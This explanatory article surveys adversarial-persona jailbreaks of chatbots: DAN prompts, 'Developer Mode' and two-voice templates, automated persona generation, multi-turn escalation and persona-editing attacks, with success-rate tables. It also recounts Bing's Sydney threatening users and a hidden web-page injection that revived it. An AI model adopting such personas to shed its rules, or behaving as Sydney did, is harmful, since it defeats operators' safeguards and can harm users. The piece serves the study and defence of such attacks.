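# Adversarial personas in deployed chatbots: how they are triggered, and whether the attacks carry over between models

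## What is an adversarial persona?

An adversarial persona is a character that a user gets a chatbot to adopt so that it will answer requests it would otherwise refuse. "Persona" means a recognisable character in the chatbot's text, with a manner of speaking and a range of things it will and won't do. An input that imposes such a character is one kind of jailbreak, which is any input designed to make a model produce what its safety training or rules are meant to prevent.

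People began jailbreaking ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 803 accounts that had posted at least one. Role-play has stayed effective longer than most of those prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and role-play was still among the most effective categories.

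### How a chatbot continues a text

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

That procedure does not require a conversation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how developers create one. They begin the text with a preamble, rather like the opening of a play script, that introduces a dialogue and describes the character the model will play. They then add the user's message and a cue for the character to speak, and the model continues from the cue. The software shows the user only the reply. Each message, from either side, is a turn. At every new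 turn the model works from the accumulated text, so everything the user has typed helps determine what comes next.

Much of a chatbot's behavior as an assistant depends on the chat format. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, but left out the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The model produced the closing lines of a data file instead of a poem, as if the request were text in a programming notebook.

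In a commercial chatbot, the system prompt serves as the preamble. It consists of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually unseen by the user. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, divides these instructions into "system" messages, which come from OpenAI, and "developer" messages, which come from whoever built the application. People ordinarily call both the system prompt.

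### Where the Assistant comes from

A chatbot that relies on a preamble alone is crude. It is also risky, because the model learned during pre-training to continue text by and about all sorts of people, including unpleasant ones. Developers therefore add a further stage, post-training, in which they run the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This includes teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. The result is the Assistant persona, the helpful default character that most people think of as "ChatGPT" or "Claude".

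Post-training doesn't delete the other characters. Developers wouldn't want it to, since novelists need a model that can voice a liar or a murderer. Anthropic described three open-weight models its researchers had studied as "only loosely tethered" to the Assistant. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, the description of the character at the start of the text is short, and the user can extend or overwrite it through the conversation. If the last several turns all belong to a scene with a pirate in it, the model is likely to continue with a pirate's line. It is less clear why a change of character should also weaken refusal, and there are several competing explanations.

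### DAN, and the idea of a "real" model

The best-known adversarial persona is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a December 2022 Reddit post by a 22-year-old student who gave only the name Walker. He had been reading a forum where users got ChatGPT to imitate a computer terminal, or to discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as a teenage "mean girl". His own prompt asked ChatGPT to pretend to be an AI that had escaped its rules. Other people were already making "evil" versions, but Walker told Business Insider that he meant his to be neutral. He thought the restrictions were blocking material that probably should have been allowed.

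Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, so they reworded it and numbered the new versions. They suspected that OpenAI had blocked the original, but OpenAI declined to comment. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added a points game and a threat that the character would cease to exist.

Many of these users believed that the polite Assistant hid a franker mind, which the persona set free. Walker told The Washington Post that his aim was "just to say, like, 'Be your real self.'" DAN 5.0's creator, quoted in Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*, wanted to bring out "the best version of ChatGPT".

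Shanahan and colleagues don't think a jailbreak reveals a model's true self. They grant that it shows a model trained on the whole range of human writing can sustain disagreeable characters, but they see no reason to treat any one of those characters as the real one behind the others. They write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the underlying model, and that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down".

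Shanahan and colleagues support this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot will name something that fits its earlier replies. If the software generates that last reply again, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A person who had picked an object at the start would name the same one both times, but the model only produced an answer at each step that was consistent with the text so far. They suggest thinking about characters the same way. Many characters are compatible with the conversation at any point, and each new line rules some out. On this view, Walker's prompt made DAN's lines probable, rather than releasing a character that already existed inside ChatGPT.

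DAN's recorded answers fit this reading fairly well. Asked who killed President Kennedy, it replied "the CIA". It also dated the singularity, the supposed moment when AI outruns human control, to 11:11 a.m. on 21 December 2045. The model probably had no knowledge of such a date for safety training to suppress, and the answer resembles what a rule-breaking computer would say in a story.

Jailbreakers were right, though, that refusal training holds back text the model can produce, and some of that text is accurate. If a persona gets a chatbot to give correct instructions for a weapon, they are as dangerous in a fictional hacker's voice as in any other, even if the persona isn't the model's hidden self.

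A bigger difficulty for the role-play view is that Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have only been pre-trained, and said the effect of later training on their metaphor was unclear. The model DAN targeted had been through that later training. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to post-trained models, arguing that post-training refines one character and leaves the basic arrangement in place, but they are unsure how complete this account is. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. This view is called the "masked shoggoth", after an internet drawing of a tentacled monster holding up a friendly face. At the other end, the model is like an operating system with no aims, and any goals belong to the characters running on it.

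One of their experiments is evidence against the strictest form of the operating-system view. They wrote a message in the user's voice that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model continue the message from the point where the coin lands. One task was a harmless probability problem and the other involved mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the base version of the same model chose the two sides about equally often. So post-training had also changed how the model writes the user's turn. But this gives little support to the idea that DAN lies beneath the Assistant, because the preference that appeared in the user's turn was the Assistant's. Even if there is a shoggoth behind the personas, it would have alien goals and no particular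 reason to be candid.

### Sydney

Users deliberately set out to impose the DAN character, but Sydney appeared without their asking for it. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chat mode in its Bing search engine, running on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. "Sydney" was an internal code name from earlier tests. The system prompt called the model Sydney but told it to identify itself as Bing Search and keep the alias private. A day later Kevin Liu, a start-up founder, got the chatbot to print these instructions, which revealed the alias.

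Over the following week, users met a moody and sometimes menacing character. It insisted to one person that the year was still 2022. It threatened others, and in a two-hour conversation it told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his marriage. Microsoft said that long sessions could "confuse" the model. Shanahan and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. The spurned lover and the machine that defends itself against humans are both stock figures in fiction, and a conversation with the right cues makes the model likely to produce their lines, whether or not the user intends it.

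By a strict definition, Sydney did not begin as an adversarial persona. Much of what those early users saw looks more like persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from its default character during a conversation. But after Microsoft tightened the rules, some users tried to bring Sydney back. They were imposing a character to get around restrictions, as Walker had.

The character has since appeared outside Microsoft. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could write as Sydney, including a rant about Roose. Meta had no evident reason to build this in, so the model presumably learned the character from press coverage and posted transcripts in its training text. Models from two companies can therefore produce the same character without sharing any code, which is one reason to take seriously the possibility that persona attacks carry over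 between models.

### What falls outside the term

Plenty of role-play is allowed. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with fixed "root" rules at the top, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. If a user asks for a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing gives way, and this isn't an attack. An adversarial persona is an attempt to use a character to get around rules that the user has no authority to change. This doesn't depend on how nasty the character is, since a poisoner in a detective story may be perfectly fine and a kindly chemistry teacher may be a jailbreak if the lesson is on making a nerve agent. Some cases are borderline, and Walker's complaint about overcautious restrictions was partly about where the border ran. The Model Spec describes intended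 behaviour, and OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully match it.

Operators set personas too. A shop may give its customer-service bot a name and an always cheerful manner. Technically this works much as DAN did, through text that describes a character, but the shop has the authority to choose its bot's manner and isn't trying to get forbidden answers. Developers must still follow root rules, so a character written to ignore them isn't legitimate even in the system prompt.

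Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user or the operator. The programmer Simon Willison was already distinguishing the two in December 2022. He wrote that injection exploits software that combines trusted and untrusted text, whereas people jailbreaking ChatGPT were using conversation to get around its training. The user is the attacker in a persona attack but may be the victim of a hidden injection. Writers don't always distinguish the terms. The Washington Post classified Liu's extraction of the Bing instructions as prompt injection, although he typed his request directly into the chat, and Shen and colleagues list injection among the strategies they found in jailbreak prompts. An attack can also be both. A website called "Bring Sydney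 Back" contained invisible text that, when Bing's chatbot read the page, overrode the system prompt and revived the Sydney character.

### The model and the product

Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT is attacking a deployed product, which includes more than a model. A deployed chatbot has a system prompt, and it may have external filters, which are separate classifiers that check what goes into the model or comes out of it. Many products also have a memory, which carries notes from earlier conversations into new ones, and custom instructions, where users record standing preferences. Text from all of these can reach the model along with the user's message. When Microsoft reined in Sydney, it changed the system around the model by capping sessions at five turns, having the application end the chat if a user asked about the chatbot's feelings, and rewriting the system prompt.

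Many jailbreak studies test only how a model replies to text sent through a developer interface. Maple and colleagues, for instance, sent each prompt as a single message with no conversation before it. They left out closed commercial models, partly because the terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. They expect what they call "guardrailed" systems, which have extra controls around the model, to resist attacks better than bare models. That is plausible, but they have not yet tested it with their benchmark.

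Tests can underestimate or overestimate how vulnerable a deployed chatbot is. A single-message test can't detect a persona that develops over twenty turns, or one that reappears the next day because the chatbot has memory. A developer interface can also let an attacker do things that an app user can't. OpenAI lets developers submit whole conversations, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so a researcher can give the model a transcript in which it has already agreed to play the part.

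Products also change without notice. In December 2022 OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told The Washington Post that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Reddit users who announced that DAN had died, or that DAN 5.0 had brought it back, were describing ChatGPT as it was that week, and they could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model, the system prompt or a filter.

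## What kinds of wording make a chatbot change character?

Users have tried to impose many characters besides DAN, and the prompts differ mainly in what they tell the model about itself. Some say it has no rules. Others ask for two answers in two voices, or claim that the model is in a special mode. A prompt can also assign a profession, name a famous figure, list personality traits, or cast the model as someone close to the user. Any of these fits in a single message, and many prompts combine several.

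### Prompts from the first year

Shen and colleagues compiled the best record of what people wrote in ChatGPT's first year. They collected 15,140 prompts of every kind from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified the jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

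The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by comparing every pair by edit distance, which is roughly the number of characters one would have to change to turn one text into the other. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar prompts into 131 "communities". About nine in ten held fewer than nine prompts, and the researchers named and tested the eleven larger ones. These groups are families of copied text, so two prompts that express the same idea in different words can land in different groups. DAN and its close variants make up the "Basic" group, but "dan" is also among the typical words of several others.

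The researchers took five prompts from each of the eleven groups and combined them with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They put each combination to six models five times and counted a response as a success if it answered the question. They also asked every question without a jailbreak.

| Model (2023) | Success with no jailbreak | Average over 55 prompts | Best prompt |
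|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The averages are a bit misleading because the questions included political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which most of the models answered freely even without a jailbreak. The effect is much clearer where the model usually refused. GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7% on questions about illegal activity, and from 0.7% to 63.2% on fraud. On lobbying, the jailbreaks lowered its answer rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. A persona can lead the model to refuse requests that fall outside its role. One prompt had given the model an erotic character, which declined to write campaign emails because that wasn't its purpose.

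### No rules, two voices, special modes

The "Basic" prompts tell the model many times that the rules belong to ChatGPT and that it is now somebody else. Once the text has established a character who never refuses, the model is under pressure to stay consistent with that character by not refusing. The "Basic" group was the earliest of the large groups and spread most widely, though it stopped spreading after October 2023.

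Prompts in the "Opposite" group ask for two replies, an ordinary one and one from a second character who always contradicts it. The model can then refuse as usual in the first reply, which presumably makes a compliant answer the natural continuation in the second. Shen and colleagues found that more than 13% of GPT-3.5's responses to these prompts were toxic (scored as abusive by a commercial classifier), compared with almost none for the "Basic" prompts. Some of that difference arose because the "Opposite" prompts told the second character to denigrate the first one's replies.

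Some prompts claim that the model is in a special mode, which changes its supposed circumstances more than its personality. In the "Advanced" group, users told ChatGPT that it was running in "Developer Mode", as if someone with the authority to lift the restrictions had already done so. The best of these prompts succeeded 99.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 98.9% on GPT-4. In another group, "Exception", users described the conversation as exempt from the usual ethical rules. Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, such claims have no force when they come from a user, but the model has to recognise that the user made them.

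Those figures can't be credited to the mode alone. "Advanced" prompts averaged 934 tokens, against 426 for "Basic" ones, and they also included orders to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that the model's knowledge was out of date, and a demand that it make up an answer if it didn't have one. That demand makes the success rate harder to interpret, since a made-up answer to a dangerous question may be useless. Length by itself doesn't seem to have been the cause, because its correlation with success across the prompts was 0.156, which was not statistically significant.

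### Professions

Assigning the model a profession makes answering part of the role, since people expect an expert to know the details and a consultant to help the client. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the user's first message told Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. The model then fulfilled several requests for unethical information.

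However, the persona did not last. When the user asked for ordinary explanations and how-to guides, the model's internal activity moved back towards the pattern typical of the Assistant and eventually returned to the normal range. The researchers chose this single conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often professional personas succeed in general. But it suggests that enough routine questions may bring the default character back, because an expert who explains things clearly is already quite close to the Assistant.

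### Famous figures and bare descriptions

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) ran the most systematic early test of named characters. In March 2023 they assigned 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT's free version. Sixty-nine were historical figures such as politicians, dictators and athletes, 12 were common names from six countries, and nine were bare descriptions like "a good person" or "a nasty person". They then asked for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, usually with a request to say something bad. An automatic classifier scored the more than half a million responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. For remarks about a particular group or thing, they generated five responses and kept the highest score.

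| Persona | Mean toxicity | Share of requests for toxic remarks answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |

A model told to play a named figure has a great deal of text to imitate, and how toxic it became seems to have depended on the character's reputation. The Richard Nixon persona scored 0.35 for toxicity and Nelson Mandela 0.13. Deshpande and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and the answers correlated with toxicity at 0.7. This fits the view of Shanahan and colleagues that the model produces whatever text suits the character. But a few words of description, with no biography or story, had more effect than any category of historical figure. "A terrible person" scored 0.64, about six times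 the default.

The study measured offensive language, which is very different from instructions for a weapon. A model that readily insults a country in a dictator's voice might still refuse to explain how to attack it. The figures are also for a model from early 2023.

Descriptions of personality can also conflict. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) begins with a system message that describes a friendly, assertive and adventurous person and tells the model to keep this persona even if the user maliciously tries to change it. The study found that text on the user's side could still reshape the persona. This is a change in personality, and a model that becomes less sociable does not necessarily become more willing to help with a crime.

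### Someone close to the user

Some prompts make the character a friend, partner or dependant, so that refusing would seem disloyal. This type of prompt has been measured the least. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses persona jailbreaks, including DAN, as coercive control, a term for the way an abuser dominates a partner through rules, threats and rewards. DAN 5.0, which uses points and threats, somewhat resembles this. The paper argues that training a model on people's preferences makes it structurally vulnerable to such treatment, in addition to that training's other known faults.

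One could accept the resemblance without accepting this explanation for it. A threat in a prompt might work because stories in which a character gives in to threats are common. *Blind Compliance* also criticizes most studies for scoring one response at a time and treating persuasion as a tactic within a single turn. If so, the usual tests can't show whether the relationship itself adds to the effect.

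A chatbot can also become less careful with a familiar user, even if nobody has asked it to play a character. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a genuine, harmless history with a user can lead a chatbot with memory to interpret a harmful request as legitimate. The paper distinguishes this from role-play jailbreaks, which deliberately change the assistant's declared identity and usually last for one prompt or session.

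### Villains on role-playing services

A user of a role-playing service may pick a villain whom the operator has already written into the system prompt. An attacker then doesn't have to impose a persona, only find a request that the villain would plausibly grant. *Disentangling Intent from Role*, *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* and *The Rise of Darkness* all deal with versions of this problem, in which the model has to stay in a legitimate role and still refuse a harmful request. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) calls it a trade-off between safety and the richness of the portrayal, and proposes a training method that accounts for how risky a given character and question are together.

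In *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026) set two automated agents against each other. One wrote requests aimed at a given character's background and beliefs, and kept notes on what had failed. The other played the character and kept notes on how to refuse without leaving the role. The researchers tested a model without the defender's notes on 100 malicious requests from each of four stages of the attacker's training. The model refused 71% of requests from the attacker trained for 250 rounds and 62% from the one trained for 1,000.

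So the attacks improved, but the undefended model still refused most of them. In the researchers' example, a user asks Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, for an undetectable poison, and the undefended model replies with a standard safety message. The researchers count this as a failure of role-play, and for a paying customer it may be one, but the model didn't provide a poison. The contest also can't show how much of the nine-point fall came from villainous personas, because the attacker's skill changed between the stages. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* reports separate gains against jailbreaks, but its averages include attacks that use ciphers and computer code, so they are weak evidence about personas.

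Other evidence suggests that newer models don't become deeply immersed in evil roles. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of that year play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model rated the performances, deducting points for each inconsistency with the character's traits. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models were worst at portraying deceit and manipulation, and often substituted crude aggression. Telling the model that it was the character, rather than that it was playing the character, made almost no difference.

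This is some evidence against the idea that a villainous role switches the Assistant off. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Yi and colleagues scored acting, and a model that plays a poisoner unconvincingly could still give a correct recipe. The biggest drop in acting scores came between flawed heroes and egoists, but most adversarial personas can answer the user's question without portraying a subtle egoist.

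### System prompt or user message

Deshpande and colleagues put their personas in the system field of OpenAI's developer interface, which they describe as setting preferences for the whole conversation. A persona placed there outranks the user's messages, and it stays at the start of the text, so it affects every reply.

Someone using the ordinary ChatGPT app can't edit the operator's system prompt, but they can type a persona into a message or save one in their custom instructions, where the product has them. Someone with a developer account can write the instructions for their own application, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can write everything the model reads. The toxicity figures from 2023 therefore show what a business building on ChatGPT could have released, perhaps by accident, not what a member of the public would have got by typing "a bad person" into the chat window.

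The user's message can be enough to change a chatbot's character, though. Shen and colleagues collected prompts that people wrote largely for the chat window, and the insider-trading persona that Qwen adopted also came from a user's message. In the personality experiment, the user's text worked even against a persona that the system message had told the model to protect. An instruction in a higher position has an advantage, but a user's message can still override it.

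### Writing personas automatically

In 2023 amateurs wrote most jailbreak prompts. Of the accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing them, 79% did so only once. The most prolific user refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied backgrounds wrote jailbreaks, then used the findings to build a prototype that generated them automatically.

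Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used an assistant model to write personas suited to the harmful request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5% of the time with these personas, compared with 0.23% without them. Another method uses an evolutionary program, which varies and recombines persona descriptions and keeps those that lower refusals. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) notes that such personas got past the defences of mainstream models and also strengthened other attacks. The paper's own defence trains a model against an adversary so that the model's judgement of a request does not depend on the role it is playing.

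An attacker working by hand had to think of a character, try it, read the refusal and try again, so it made sense to share a prompt that worked. A program can write a different character for each request. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of attempts on three Anthropic models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored open-weight model on local hardware wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved. The methods that rewrote a prompt after a refusal usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, if they succeeded at all. Franco gave up one of the planned campaigns because of the computing expense.

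### What has lost force

The fixed jailbreak prompts of 2023 have lost most of their effect on the best-defended models. Shen and colleagues found an early drop when they repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. The success rate without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so the model had not become stricter about the questions themselves. The November version even refused to add one and one when the request came with some of the old prompts.

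This suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise the prompts, or had put something in front of it to detect them. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard. It was fairly easy to get around, since altering about a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. At the end of 2023, then, the ideas behind the prompts still worked even though particular wordings had stopped working.

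By 2026 there is stronger evidence that the old templates rarely work. Franco applied six fixed transformations to every request, one of them DAN-style role-play, and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Together the six succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Claude Fable 5. Franco pools the results, but even if every success had come from the role-play template, its success rate would have been about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

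Role-play that a program writes anew for each request has remained more effective. Franco also tested persuasive rewording, using appeals to authority, role-play and hypothetical cases, with one attempt per request and no feedback. It succeeded 3.0% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on the later Fable 5.1. The rise between the two Fable models suggests that newer models aren't always harder to persuade, although part of it may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. The results don't separate role-play from the other kinds of persuasion.

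Researchers still test models with the old templates. *Objective Matters* (2026), which examines how further training affects a model's safety, includes DAN and a role-play prompt among its five simple jailbreak tests. Adapting an open-weight model may undo some of the protection its developer added, so old prompts are worth trying again on the adapted model.

### Personas as one ingredient

Experienced attackers now tend to combine a persona with other techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from skilled testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer. The other nine relied on techniques such as role-play, injected instructions and strings of characters added to the prompt, and some of the 28 combined several strategies. The selection was meant to cover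 realistic techniques, so the proportions don't measure how common each one is. Unlike a persona alone, a cipher can hide a request from a filter.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines an authoritative persona, a contrastive structure and a demand that the model assess itself. The model could resist each of these separately, but not all three together. The paper attributes this to the combination overloading the model's process for tracking whose instructions count. That may be right, but the combination could also succeed simply because the three partial pressures add up.

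A persona can also affect whether an attack works when the attack makes no use of it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave target models different personas and then attacked them with automatically optimised strings added to the end of a request. The persona a model had when it answered strongly affected whether the attack worked. Telling the attacking program about the persona in advance did not improve the attack, and in 79.6% of cases the program produced the same string with or without that information.

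## How can a persona take hold over a conversation?

Most of the prompts described so far fit in a single message, but in a multi-turn attack the user spreads the attempt over several exchanges.

After a few turns, much of the text that the model is continuing consists of its own replies. When a user first announces a character, the model has only a description to work from. Once it has written four answers in that character's voice, a fifth in the same voice is a likely continuation, and a refusal would be inconsistent with the earlier answers. Each message can also look harmless on its own. For example, a question about a character's job gives a filter that checks messages one at a time no reason to block it. The attacker sees every reply and can change direction after a refusal.

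*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, compared dialogues of two to six turns with single prompts aimed at the same harmful goals. The dialogues succeeded more often, even though their individual messages could look benign on their own. However, a separate program generated the single prompts, so the gap may partly reflect differences in attack quality.

### Cisco's tests of commercial models

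In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the networking company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The researchers gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions, which doesn't necessarily involve a persona. The headline's claim that success rates "hit 88%" matches the highest rate in a report Cisco published in May, but that rate was for xAI's Grok and covered many kinds of harmful request.

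For the May report, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the whole group. The overall success rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
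| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most of these models were much easier to attack over several turns, but Amazon's three Nova models all resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The single-turn and multi-turn tests seem to have used different mixes of requests, so the change for any one model isn't purely an effect of conversation. *MT-JailBench* (2026) cautions that attack success rates also depend on how many turns and retries the tester allows and on who judges the result. In an earlier test of eight open-weight models, Cisco found multi-turn success rates between two and ten times the single-turn rates.

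In the May test, Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families. "Role-Play / Persona Adoption" had the highest success rate, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. The differences between models were much larger, at least 79 points within every family. In some of the role-play attacks, the persona may have been the attacker's rather than the model's, as when a user pretends to be a nurse. Conley and Chang list adopting personas among the things that real attackers do. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the rates don't describe the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

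A persona can take hold across turns in at least three ways. The user can shift the model's character gradually over the conversation, set up a complete character and exploit it later, or leave instructions in the system's persistent memory.

### Changing a character through the history

The most detailed measurements of gradual change are of personality. Sandhan and colleagues' *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* defines a task called "persona editing", in which an operator's system prompt gives the model a personality and an attacker who can write only on the user's side tries to reverse it. The assumed attacker wants to spoil a company's service, for example by making an agreeable tutor disagreeable.

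They describe personality by the "Big Five" traits of psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model answers a personality questionnaire before and after the attack, and receives a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. Their measure of success, the Successful Trait Influence Rate, is

STIR = (100 / 4n) × Σ max(0, dᵢ × (afterᵢ − beforeᵢ))

where n is the number of traits under attack, and dᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants trait i to rise and −1 if the attacker wants it to fall. The 4 is the furthest a score can move. If the attacker wants to lower one trait and it drops from 5 to 2, the result is 75%. Movement in the wrong direction counts as zero.

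Their attack doesn't order the model to change. It puts questionnaire-style statements into the user's text, with the answers that a person of the opposite personality would give. The researchers compared it with eight other methods on models released mostly in 2024 and early 2025. These are the STIR scores on one of their three questionnaires, for their own attack and two of the others:

| Model | Unrelated text | DAN-style role-play | Opposite-personality answers |
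|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.2 | 92.5 | 95.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.4 | 32.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 61.8 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 1.6 | 73.5 | 76.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.7 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.7 | 80.6 | 69.8 |
| ChatHaruhi | 6.9 | 37.7 | 45.0 |

Unrelated text had very little effect, so a long context is not enough to change a model's personality. The content also has to push toward a different one. DAN-style role-play had no effect on GPT-4o but almost completely reversed DeepSeek-V3's personality. On this questionnaire, the opposite-personality answers had the largest effect of any method on four of the eight models, though on two of those the lead was less than a tenth of a point.

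All of these scores come from a single long user message. The researchers tested attacks that build up over several turns only on GPT-4o, targeting one trait at a time and adding five examples per turn. The trait moved further with each turn, and enough turns could drive it to the opposite extreme. But because each turn also added examples, we can't tell from this experiment whether splitting the same examples across turns makes them more effective.

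Nor did Sandhan and colleagues measure harmful answers. A STIR of 90% is therefore not comparable with an attack success rate of 90%.

It is also not certain how deep the change of personality goes. A model that has just read a list of questionnaire answers may simply continue the pattern when given another questionnaire. Sandhan and colleagues argue that ordinary imitation of the context can't explain the change, because adjectives and metaphors suggesting the opposite personality did not shift the models much. That holds for GPT-4o, but the adjectives moved Claude 3.5 Haiku by 35%. Their test on realistic cases in tutoring, mental health and customer support is a better check, and human raters and a language model gave similar scores. The attack reached at most about 30% in that test on Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, compared with over 80% on the questionnaire, so the personality in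 the models' everyday replies also changed, but much less.

The researchers tried three guardrails. Adding examples of the original personality slowed the change but didn't prevent it, and would need about as much text as the attack. Warning the model about manipulation worked best at first but failed once the attack grew past a certain size. Rewording the user's text before the model read it was unreliable, because the new wording sometimes restored the original personality and sometimes preserved the attacker's meaning.

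### A character set up first and used later

A user can also present the whole character at the start and then change only what they ask of it. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), for instance, starts with a long biography and asks forbidden questions only afterwards. The opening exchanges contain nothing the model would refuse, and its replies become part of the role-play in which the user later makes the harmful request.

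A character that exists only in the conversation has less authority than one in the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent whose persona was no longer in its system-level instructions but remained in the conversation. The paper treats the outcome as a reversion to an underlying identity, though the agent could contradict its persona and then resume speaking as the character. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window can create only this weaker kind of persona.

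### Instructions that stay in memory

Park, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Attack*, call their method "memory injection". "Memory" here means the record of the current conversation, not notes that a product saves and brings into later ones. They sent a model three preparatory messages, which got it to play the part of another language model, and then asked a harmful question in the same conversation.

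Researchers tried 60 harmful questions on GPT-4o and on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, using two memory designs. In the "manual" design, software pasted the earlier exchanges in front of each new message. In the "state-based" design, the system kept an internal record and updated it after every exchange. For comparison, the researchers also combined everything into one message.

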